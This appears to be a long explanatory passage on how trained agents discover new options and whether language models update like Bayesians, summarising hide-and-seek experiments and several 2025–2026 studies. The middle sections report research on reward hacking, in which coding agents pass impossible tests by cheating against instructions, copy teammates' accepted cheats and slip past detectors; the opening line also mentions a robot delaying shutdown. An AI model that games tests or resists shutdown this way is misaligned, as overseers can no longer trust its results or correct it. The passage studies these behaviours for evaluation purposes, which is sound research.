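A robot can discover eight new ways to delay shutdown just by combining its existing commands differently. So an engineer who calls an agent's set of actions fixed could mean that its primitive actions never change, or that the plans it can find never change. Many trained agents have fixed primitive actions, but the plans they can find usually change.

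Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) allowed for both in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. They use the term "options" for primitive actions, such as muscle twitches, and for longer courses of action, such as picking up an object or going to lunch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an option as having a set of situations where it can begin, a rule for acting while it lasts, and a probability of stopping in each situation. A primitive action is an option that lasts exactly one step. Longer options can respond to events along the way, unlike the walking robot's fixed sequences of four moves.

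### Placing stones and sending requests

A Go program can only place a stone on one of 361 points or pass. An agent with network access may have equally simple primitive actions, such as adding a character to a request or sending it. Both have more plans than anyone could list, but a plan in Go can only produce an arrangement of stones, whereas a request can run programs on other computers. Other people wrote those programs and may change them, so the agent's old commands can gain new effects without anyone altering the agent.

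Training also limits which plans an agent finds. A Go program could arrange its stones into an insult that distracts a human opponent. But a program that has only played simulated games has never faced anyone who could read the insult, so it can't have learned that the insult works. It is hard to imagine a Go agent "jumping out of the game", as the researcher Igor Mordatch put it in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

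### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

Mordatch had worked on an experiment at OpenAI in which agents with very few moves kept finding new plans. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

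Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers had to stand still for the first 96. At every later step, the hiders scored +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. Neither team earned anything for handling boxes or ramps. A hider that decides at each step whether to grab and whether to lock has 4²⁴⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴, possible sequences of those choices, even ignoring movement.

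| Strategy | Team | Games played by then | What it exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running and chasing** | Both | Early in training | Only being seen affects the score |
| **Fort building** | Hiders | 25 million | Hiders can move and lock boxes while the seekers stand still |
| **Ramp use** | Seekers | 100 million | A ramp lets a seeker jump into a fort |
| **Ramp defence** | Hiders | 110 million | Seekers can't unlock a ramp that hiders have locked |
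| **Box surfing** | Seekers | 380 million | Agents can push themselves along even when they are off the ground |
| **Surf defence** | Hiders | 458 million | Hiders can lock the boxes too before the seekers start |

To surf, a seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and pushes itself forward, and the box moves with it to the hiders' fort.

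Quanta Magazine reports that the first four strategies did not surprise the researchers, who expected ramp defence to be the last. The figure for the sixth strategy also comes from Quanta. OpenAI later described strategies that "we did not know our environment supported".

The strategies the agents found depended on more than the moves available to them. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, only four strategies appeared, and when they also cut each team to one agent, only two did. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around it, but they pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in.

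### Whose awareness grew?

The designers' awareness clearly grew. They had written the rule that lets agents push themselves along in mid-air, and they knew that agents could climb ramps and grab boxes. But they had not put these facts together, just as the conservationist had not connected her moth with the idea of a pest, so by Steele and Stefánsson's definition they were unaware of box surfing. If they had assumed that locked ramps would keep seekers out, the discovery expanded the set of possibilities they recognized.

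It is less clear whether the seekers became aware of a new option. A seeker's policy is a neural network that assigns probabilities to primitive actions at each step, which does not require a list of plans. Over hundreds of millions of games, training raised the probability of moves that led to reward. An early seeker could not have taken box surfing into account, so it was unaware of it in Steele and Stefánsson's sense. But a later seeker that surfs reliably may have acquired something more like a habit than an option it weighs against others. Mordatch told Quanta Magazine that it was unclear whether the agents organise knowledge as humans do.

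An outside observer can still model the change as the discovery of a new option without settling whether such a network has credences. An engineer who listed the permitted primitive actions would still have allowed all six strategies.

### A cheat that spreads through a team

The seekers had to discover box surfing by trial and error, but agents built on language models can also read what their teammates have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether reading teammates' work spreads reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

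The agents worked on programming problems like those introduced in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). One test in each problem requires a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Agents that cheated wrote code that gave the wrong answer for that test, although their instructions forbade this.

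Vaid ran 17 experiments with preregistered plans and predictions. They involved six models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Four fifths of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

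These comparisons probably overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. Live agents produced most of the cheats, so agents were more likely to see cheats on problems where they were more likely to cheat anyway. On one of the network problems, no agent cheated, even though Vaid had planted a cheater. But Vaid also planted cheats in otherwise similar records, which avoids this bias. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

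### A new option or a sign of permission?

Vaid considers two explanations. The agents may not have thought of the cheat until they saw it in the record, which then added an option to their menu. Or cheating may already have been one of their options, and the record made it seem allowed. Four conditions from three of the experiments, all with the same model, help to compare these explanations.

| | No cheat in view | A teammate's cheat in view |
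|---|---|---|
| **No mention of acceptance** | 4 of 68 cheated (6%) | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| **Told that code passing the visible tests is accepted** | 30 of 68 (44%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

In the bottom right condition, the record also labelled the cheat as accepted. Nearly half of the agents in the bottom left condition produced a cheat after reading a single sentence about acceptance, although they had seen no cheat. This is hard to explain if agents cheat only after someone shows them how. Official approval alone can't easily explain the top right figure, because that record didn't indicate that anyone had accepted the cheat.

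Rejecting cheats did little to stop other agents from copying them, which is also evidence that approval doesn't fully explain the copying. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still copied it. In another experiment, showing agents a working cheat as a snippet with no author raised the number who cheated from 4 to 12 of 60.

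Other results support permission as the explanation. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised. Warnings from honest teammates had a larger effect. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The warned agents could still see the cheat's code, so awareness of the cheat was not enough to make them use it.

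Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) show in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that news about others can change agents' choices even when their options stay the same. The agents chose from a list of five suppliers under a regulation that favoured the two expensive, certified ones. News that another company had been fined raised one model's share of compliant choices, that of Grok 4.1 Fast, from 8 to 92 per cent.

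Vaid's design cannot fully separate the two explanations. A record that shows how to cheat also shows that a teammate did it, and an agent might take even the anonymous snippet as a hint. The sentence about acceptance might also lead agents to search harder for a way to pass, and so help them find a method. There may be a third influence too. In one experiment, no agents cheated when the record was empty, but 14 per cent did after seeing six honest teammates fail. Those agents had seen no cheating or approval of it, only evidence that honest code would not pass.

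Most of these agents probably did not meet a wholly new option, because their instructions already named the forbidden trick of treating test inputs as special cases. The example added working code and a reason to think that others used it. This is closer to learning how to carry out a known option, and changing one's view of it, than to awareness growth.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, likewise argue that an agent must be both able and willing to cheat. An experimenter could distinguish ability from willingness by first measuring which cheats each agent can write when it has permission, and then varying examples and permission separately.

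### Testing for behaviour that nobody anticipated

Evaluators often test AI systems by looking for particular kinds of misbehaviour, so they can find only the kinds they thought of. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by checking the result instead of the method. No program could pass all their tests without cheating, so a full pass showed that a program had cheated, even if nobody had foreseen how.

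They sorted the cheats into four kinds afterwards. On one set of tasks, each kind made up more than 14 per cent of the cheats by OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. A detector that looked only for altered test files would therefore have missed more than 42 per cent of those cheats. Making the test files read-only stopped agents from altering them but didn't prevent the other kinds of cheating. Hu and colleagues' detector had a similar gap. It covered three known ways of cheating, and some of their models used another.

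Checking results works only if there is an outcome that an agent can't reach without breaking a rule. Hide-and-seek had no such outcome, because box surfing broke no rule of the game. Box surfing only slightly increased how far boxes moved. Baker and colleagues warn that neither scores nor statistics like this are a reliable way to tell whether agents have learned something new, so somebody had to watch the games.

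The conditions of a test matter as much as the list of behaviours. In Vaid's experiment with failing teammates, none of the 155 agents in small teams with an empty record cheated. At the 95 per cent confidence level, this puts the true rate below about 2 per cent, but only for agents with an empty record. Vaid concludes that evaluators should let agents see the graded work of others. Okamoto and colleagues found that scores on standard benchmarks did not predict which models would follow the regulation. Testing only first attempts can also mislead. Some of the models that Hu and colleagues tested rarely copied a cheat at first but did so after their own code failed. An evaluation may even fail to confine the agents it is testing, as in the case that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined.

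Evaluators also have to decide when to stop looking. De Morgan's rule, which the tenant could apply to earlier leases, gives a rough guide. By the same arithmetic as for the robot with a 1/t chance per search, the chance of seeing nothing new between game T and a later game T′ is

T / T′

By this rule, after ramp defence appeared at 110 million games, the chance of nothing new by 380 million was 110 / 380, or about 29 per cent, so the designers should have thought a fifth strategy more likely than not. The figure is rough because the rule assumes that the games all come from the same unchanging source, and agents change as they train. Still, a long quiet period is reassuring only if it is long compared with everything that came before it.

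After 458 million games, the same rule gives an even chance that a seventh strategy will appear by 916 million. Baker and colleagues thought the agents would probably not go beyond six, because the arena limits how many strategies are possible. They may be right, although they had also expected the agents to stop at four.

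## Language models and the limits of Bayesian descriptions

The rules for awareness growth are about credences and possibilities, so to apply them to a trained network, such as a hide-and-seek agent's, we have to say what in the network counts as a credence or a possibility. There are several candidates in a language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) of a text.

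| Where to look | Credences | Set of possibilities | What changes the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Next-token probabilities** | The probability of each continuation | Every string of tokens | Only a new vocabulary |
| **Answers to questions** | The probabilities the model states | The hypotheses that the question or the model lists | A longer list |
| **Internal activations** | The beliefs that researchers can decode | Whatever the decoder covers | Retraining |
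| **Actions** | The credences that would make sense of its choices | The options and outcomes that affect its choices | Training, new tools or a reminder |

Judged by its next-token probabilities, a language model is a perfect Bayesian for a trivial reason. Its probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, so

P(continuation | prompt) = P(prompt followed by continuation) / P(prompt)

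is true by construction. Standard models also give every token a probability above 0, so they can condition on any text, including one about a moth that becomes a pest. The harder question is whether a model is also Bayesian about the things that a text describes.

### An agent that never meets a new possibility

AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, starts with a complete list of hypotheses, covering every environment that a computer program could generate.

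1. Before it observes anything, AIXI gives each environment a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
2. After each observation, it multiplies every weight by the probability that the environment gave to that observation, and rescales the weights.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the environments.

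Suppose one environment needs a 10-bit program and another needs a 30-bit program. The simpler one starts with 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight of the other. If the simpler one gives each observation a probability of 1/2 and the other gives each a probability of 1, the two have equal weights after 20 observations.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, notes that an observation refutes an environment exactly when the environment gave that observation probability 0. AIXI can lose hypotheses this way but never gains any. De Canson thinks all growth in awareness is refinement, in which an agent draws finer distinctions. AIXI's awareness can't grow even this way, because AIXI already draws every distinction that a program could draw.

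According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though others may do better in particular environments. With some priors, AIXI can keep following one policy forever even though a better one exists. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes cases in which this happens because the first policy works tolerably well. AIXI then resembles the tribe that never skips its ritual, except that it has considered the better policy and wrongly expects it to go badly.

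Nobody can build AIXI, because finding K for an environment would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those programs will ever finish. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a deeper problem. AIXI has to be far bigger than the environment it learns about, but a real agent is part of its environment and therefore smaller.

### When the truth is not on the list

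*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out that Bayesian agents typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. Although this assumption is weak for AIXI, it is strong for any agent that can run on a real computer.

Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either 50 or 90 per cent of the time, while the true figure is 70. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, the odds in favour of 50 per cent have grown by a factor of about 10³¹. The agent is practically certain that the coin is fair, and further tosses will only make it more certain. A fair coin would almost never land heads 700 times in 1,000, so an onlooker can tell that neither hypothesis is right. But conditionalisation only compares the agent's existing hypotheses with each other, so it never leads the agent to look for another.

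*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) limits the damage. For any hypothesis on the list with starting weight w,

total expected error over n observations ≤ ln(1/w) + D(n)

Here the error is the squared difference between the agent's predictions and the true probabilities, and D(n) measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth over n observations. If the truth is on the list, its D(n) is 0 and the total error stays finite. If D(n) grows more slowly than n for some hypothesis, the average error still shrinks to 0. In the coin example, D(n) grows by about 0.08 with each toss even for the closer hypothesis, and the agent keeps predicting that heads will come up half the time.

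### Prompts as evidence

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This is called in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that the model works out which hidden concept the examples share. Formally,

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts c of P(answer | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt)

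Suppose a language model has learned three patterns, with credence 0.6 in doubling, 0.3 in adding two, and 0.1 in squaring. If the prompt contains "2 → 4", the credences stay the same because the example fits all three patterns. If the next example is "3 → 9", only squaring still fits, so its credence rises to 1.

Xie and colleagues built a small artificial training set to study this. Two kinds of network trained on it could then learn from examples in prompts. Like large models, the networks were sensitive to the order of the examples. An agent that regarded the examples as independent would ignore their order. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to steering, in which researchers directly alter a model's internal activations.

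On this view, a model conditions on a new possibility in a prompt rather than discovering it. Telling a model that the tenant's landlord might sell the flat shifts its credences among concepts it already had. The account therefore does not allow for awareness growth during a conversation. If none of the concepts from training fits the examples, the model is in the same position as the agent with two hypotheses about the coin.

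### Networks trained to match Bayes

Engineers can also build the match to Bayes into the training. To make a prior-fitted network, they repeatedly draw a task from a prior of their choice, generate data from it, and train the network to predict a data point they have held back. Suppose each task is a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Among all the simulated coins that land heads seven times in ten, the next toss is heads 8/12, or about 67 per cent, of the time. If the network predicts heads with probability q, its average loss in those cases is

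−(2/3) × ln q − (1/3) × ln(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = 2/3. A network that minimises this loss gives the Bayesian answer without ever calculating a posterior.

*Position* (2025), which argues for wider use of these networks, reports that they can match Bayesian prediction for many priors. But the designers' prior limits what the network can learn. If a real coin tends to repeat its last result but none of the simulated coins did, the network should still give heads a probability of one half after five heads followed by five tails. The designers have to retrain the network to add the missing kind of coin.

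### The martingale tests

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested ordinary language models for a feature of Bayesian learning called the martingale property. It applies when the order of the data does not matter. A learner's prediction should then stay the same, on average, if it first imagines some further data, because imagined data contain no news. In the coin example, the chance of heads is now 8/12. An imagined head would raise it to 9/13 and an imagined tail would lower it to 8/13, and

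(2/3) × 9/13 + (1/3) × 8/13 = 2/3

Awareness Reflection likewise makes present credences equal expected later ones, but it concerns new awareness instead of new data.

Falck and colleagues gave language models a set of observations, had them generate more, and compared the results with those of a standard Bayesian model. The language models were versions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though the researchers did not run every test on every model.

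| Data | Observations given | Observations generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coin tosses** | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, except for GPT-4 on two of three coins |
| **Coin tosses** | 50 | 100 | Departures more frequent |
| **Numbers from a bell curve** | 100 | 50 | All models except GPT-3.5 clearly outside the range |
| **Patients with a symptom and a disease** | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both outside the range |

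The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian's would.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They are right about data whose order is irrelevant, because the models did not treat the observations as interchangeable. But the models did not break the laws of probability, since their probabilities for whole texts are always consistent. A Bayesian who suspected that a coin's bias was changing could fail the test too. Falck and colleagues also point out that small errors add up over long runs. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going astray at each step has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100.

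Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in context. A model's probability for each answer to such a question can be measured exactly. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the model with a few of its own independent answers, or training it to make its early probabilities match its later ones, reduced the drift. *Position* reports a similar brief drift in prior-fitted networks.

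Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient. A model that answered "B" to everything with complete certainty would be stable and so have this property.

### Credences that belong to a conversation

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state their credences and checked whether a bookmaker could construct a Dutch book from the answers. When they asked related questions in separate chats, the bookmaker could do so in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro was exploitable in 3 of 30 cases and Gemma-4-31B in one. So if these models have consistent credences at all, the credences seem to belong to a conversation and not to the network as a whole.

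They then had models identify invented proteins from experimental results, and supplied all the probabilities. Without written reasoning, every model ended with at least 30 percentage points less credence in the right answer than an exact Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments. With written reasoning, newer models came close to the exact answer in the simpler version of the task. In a harder version that needed simulation, Gemini's output included results from simulations it had not run, but its performance matched the Bayesian reasoner's once it could execute code.

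An older model shows how badly updating can go without such help. In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), GPT-4o gave a credence of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan. After reading 25 facts for it and 25 against it, GPT-4o gave 0.51. If the facts were equally strong, they should have cancelled out, and the credence should have stayed at 0.96.

Filbry and colleagues also used the game of 20 Questions, with any animal as a possible answer. No model can list every animal, so they kept a working list and removed and added animals after each question. They describe the additions as a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating. Their Bayesian standard gives every animal on the current list equal initial credence and then applies the evidence. Adding an animal therefore leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, so the standard follows reverse Bayesianism by construction.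 The experiment does not isolate how the models' own credences responded to each addition.

### Training a model on a Bayesian's choices

Qiu and colleagues trained language models to copy a Bayesian assistant that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant suggests one of three flights, then sees which one the user prefers. It has to work out how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines what this training did to Gemma-2 9B by comparing the model with one trained on the users' actual choices.

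| | Trained on the Bayesian's recommendations | Trained on users' actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommends the same flight as the Bayesian** | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| **Responds correctly when researchers insert a belief** | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| **Agreement if an exact calculation uses its decoded beliefs** | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The second row matters most, because researchers can often decode information from a network that the network does not use. When the activations that encoded a belief about the user were changed, the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations largely changed as they should. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The last row suggests that this model makes nearly full use of its beliefs, and that its remaining errors come mainly from inaccurate beliefs.

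This is good evidence that part of a network can act as credences. Tsvilodub and colleagues still deny that the model is a genuine Bayesian decision maker, partly because its beliefs are spread over many layers and tokens and it does not fully use them. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes similar training with a Bayesian teacher that also chooses which questions to ask.

But the flight task has a fixed set of possibilities. If a user cared about legroom, the Bayesian assistant would attribute their choices to some mixture of time, stops and price. A model that copied this assistant perfectly would have the same unawareness.

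### Options a model can name but leaves out

In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models notice that gathering information can remove an option. In one of 60 short stories, a dance will happen only if a dragon head was on the van when it left. The agent can travel back in time and load the head, but it cannot change anything it has seen in a record. If it looks at a photo that shows the head still in the hall, it can no longer load the head. The agent should therefore not look at the photo and should read only the notice it needs for another choice.

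| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read the harmful record** | 28% | 39% | 56% |
| **Read it with a reminder on every record** | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| **Success without the reminder (best possible 91%)** | 82% | 76% | 67% |

The reminder was only that reading the record can make some changes impossible, which follows from the rule the models had already seen. It also appeared on harmless records. The models kept reading the records they needed. After a harmful read, Haiku and Luna almost never tried to make the change it had made impossible, so they understood the rule.

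This failure counts as unawareness by Steele and Stefánsson's definition, because the models could work out what a record would rule out but often didn't do so before reading it. DeepSeek Flash largely avoided the failure, reading the harmful record in only 4 per cent of cases.

A model can also consider an option and then fail to take it, which is not unawareness. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this the knowing-doing gap and measures it by comparing a model's written calculation of the best option with the option it then picks. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgements about whether they needed a tool with whether they used it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B much more often judged correctly and failed to act than the reverse, a difference of 42.58 points. With reasoning, the difference fell to 1.96. A model that recognises the need for a tool only when someone asks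 may be unaware of that need while planning. But if it recognises the need while planning and still doesn't use the tool, unawareness doesn't explain the failure.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In one set of everyday computer tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution. It saw this documentation in 97.54 per cent of attempts but used the command in 0.53 per cent. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity. But an agent might avoid the command because using it looks like cheating, and Vaid's experiments with agent teams showed how much apparent permission can matter. Zhang's result is clearer evidence of unawareness because the models in that study had no reason to want to lose an option.

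### Changes that are not conditioning

When a model reads a prompt, it conditions on the text and its weights stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and usually nobody can name a prompt that would have had the same effect. Inventing an event that the model "learned" would explain no more than inventing one for the filmgoer.

Fine-tuning can also narrow the range of plans a model tries. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of a model on the kind of everyday tasks they later tested it on, and another on a wider range of computer tasks. With solutions available to both, the narrowly trained version succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2 against 34.5 per cent). But it used the solutions less often, and it solved slightly fewer tasks over ten attempts (65.8 against 69.0 per cent).

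A model can condition on the description of a new tool, but the tool also changes what the model's commands can do. In programming tasks, a file-editing tool made agents more successful but less likely to use a solution they had found. A model whose fine-tuning had not included the editor used the solution 14 to 48 per cent less often when it had the editor, depending on the surrounding software. The solution was still available and just as useful, so the new option had partly displaced an old one.

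### Do the old odds survive a longer list?

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) come closest to testing reverse Bayesianism in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*. They studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. In nearly 300,000 calls, they compared the odds between the right label and its strongest rival before and after adding a third label.

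Even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability typically changed these odds by a factor of about 1.2, after allowing for random variation. Adding one label changed the odds more, by a factor of two to three, in a small language model that read the labels in its prompt. A third system, which scored each label separately, kept the odds almost constant.

These results count against treating such outputs as credences that obey the ratio rule. They do not test the rule directly, because each call started afresh, so no model had credences over the short list and then became aware of something new. Some added labels were also paraphrases of old ones, which the rule does not cover.

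Language models also have trouble with refinement, where a possibility is split into parts whose credences should add up to the credence of the whole. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Jev's probability for "A or B" was 0.137 lower than the sum of its separate probabilities for A and B, and Qwen3.8-27B's was 0.041 lower. *JevBench* (2026) includes routine checks for both requirements, one that adds an irrelevant option and one that splits an option in two.

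### An experiment on reverse Bayesianism

A direct test would have to elicit a model's credences, mention a hypothesis it had left out, and elicit them again. No such test seems to exist for language models. One could run it as follows:

1. Write several hundred short cases, such as a pump that has stopped working. In 50 separate chats per case, ask the model for every explanation it takes seriously, with a probability for each.
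2. Keep the cases with a possible explanation that appears in none of the 50 lists, although the model describes it correctly when asked.
3. In a new chat, ask for the list again and then mention the missing explanation. Choose it at random from a longer set and tell the model so, because otherwise the mention itself would be evidence.
4. Ask for all the probabilities again and, for two old explanations A and B, calculate

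shift = ln(P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)) − ln(P(A) / P(B))

Reverse Bayesianism requires this shift to be 0.

In some chats, researchers should mention nothing new before asking again, to measure how much the answers vary anyway. In others, they should mention an explanation that was already on the list. In a third group, they should mention a new explanation that independent judges think favours A over B, as simple language favoured a thriller. A model that kept its old ratio in this third group would be following the rule where it should not. Researchers could also include the full list from the start in fresh chats, to see what probabilities the model gives when the new possibility is there all along.

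If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4 and their true average is 0, about 175 cases give a 90 per cent chance of confirming that the average is within 0.1 of 0. An average near 0 doesn't show that the individual shifts are small, because they can cancel out, as they did among the people who watched balls drawn from an urn. The researchers should run the test with and without written reasoning, since a model that reasons may simply apply the arithmetic. They should also have the model choose something, such as which spare part to order, because the beliefs it reports may not be the ones that guide its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) studies whether they are.

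### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

If an agent's stated credences are unreliable, one can try to infer its beliefs from what it does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a model of the world guides an agent's behaviour and prove bounds on how the agent will behave in an environment where nobody has observed it. These bounds limit what anyone can predict from behaviour alone, however much of it they have seen.

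An agent's behaviour may reveal only a range for its credence. Suppose a delivery robot always takes a bridge that shortens its trip by 10 minutes, although a closure would add 60. If the robot minimises its expected travel time, its credence in a closure must be below 1/6. In another city, where its credence is the same but a closure would add only 20 minutes, the expected delay is below about 3.3 minutes, so the robot will still take the bridge. If a closure would add 120 minutes, the expected delay could be anything from 0 to 20 minutes, so the robot's past behaviour doesn't settle whether it will take the bridge.

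*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support to the assumption about a world model. It proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode a model of its environment in its policy. But the proof does not show how the agent uses that model, and the result applies only to environments that the agent can learn to model.

The forecast also assumes that the robot's credence in a closure stays the same. If the robot took the bridge because it had never considered closures, we can't infer from its past trips how high its credence will be once somebody mentions one.
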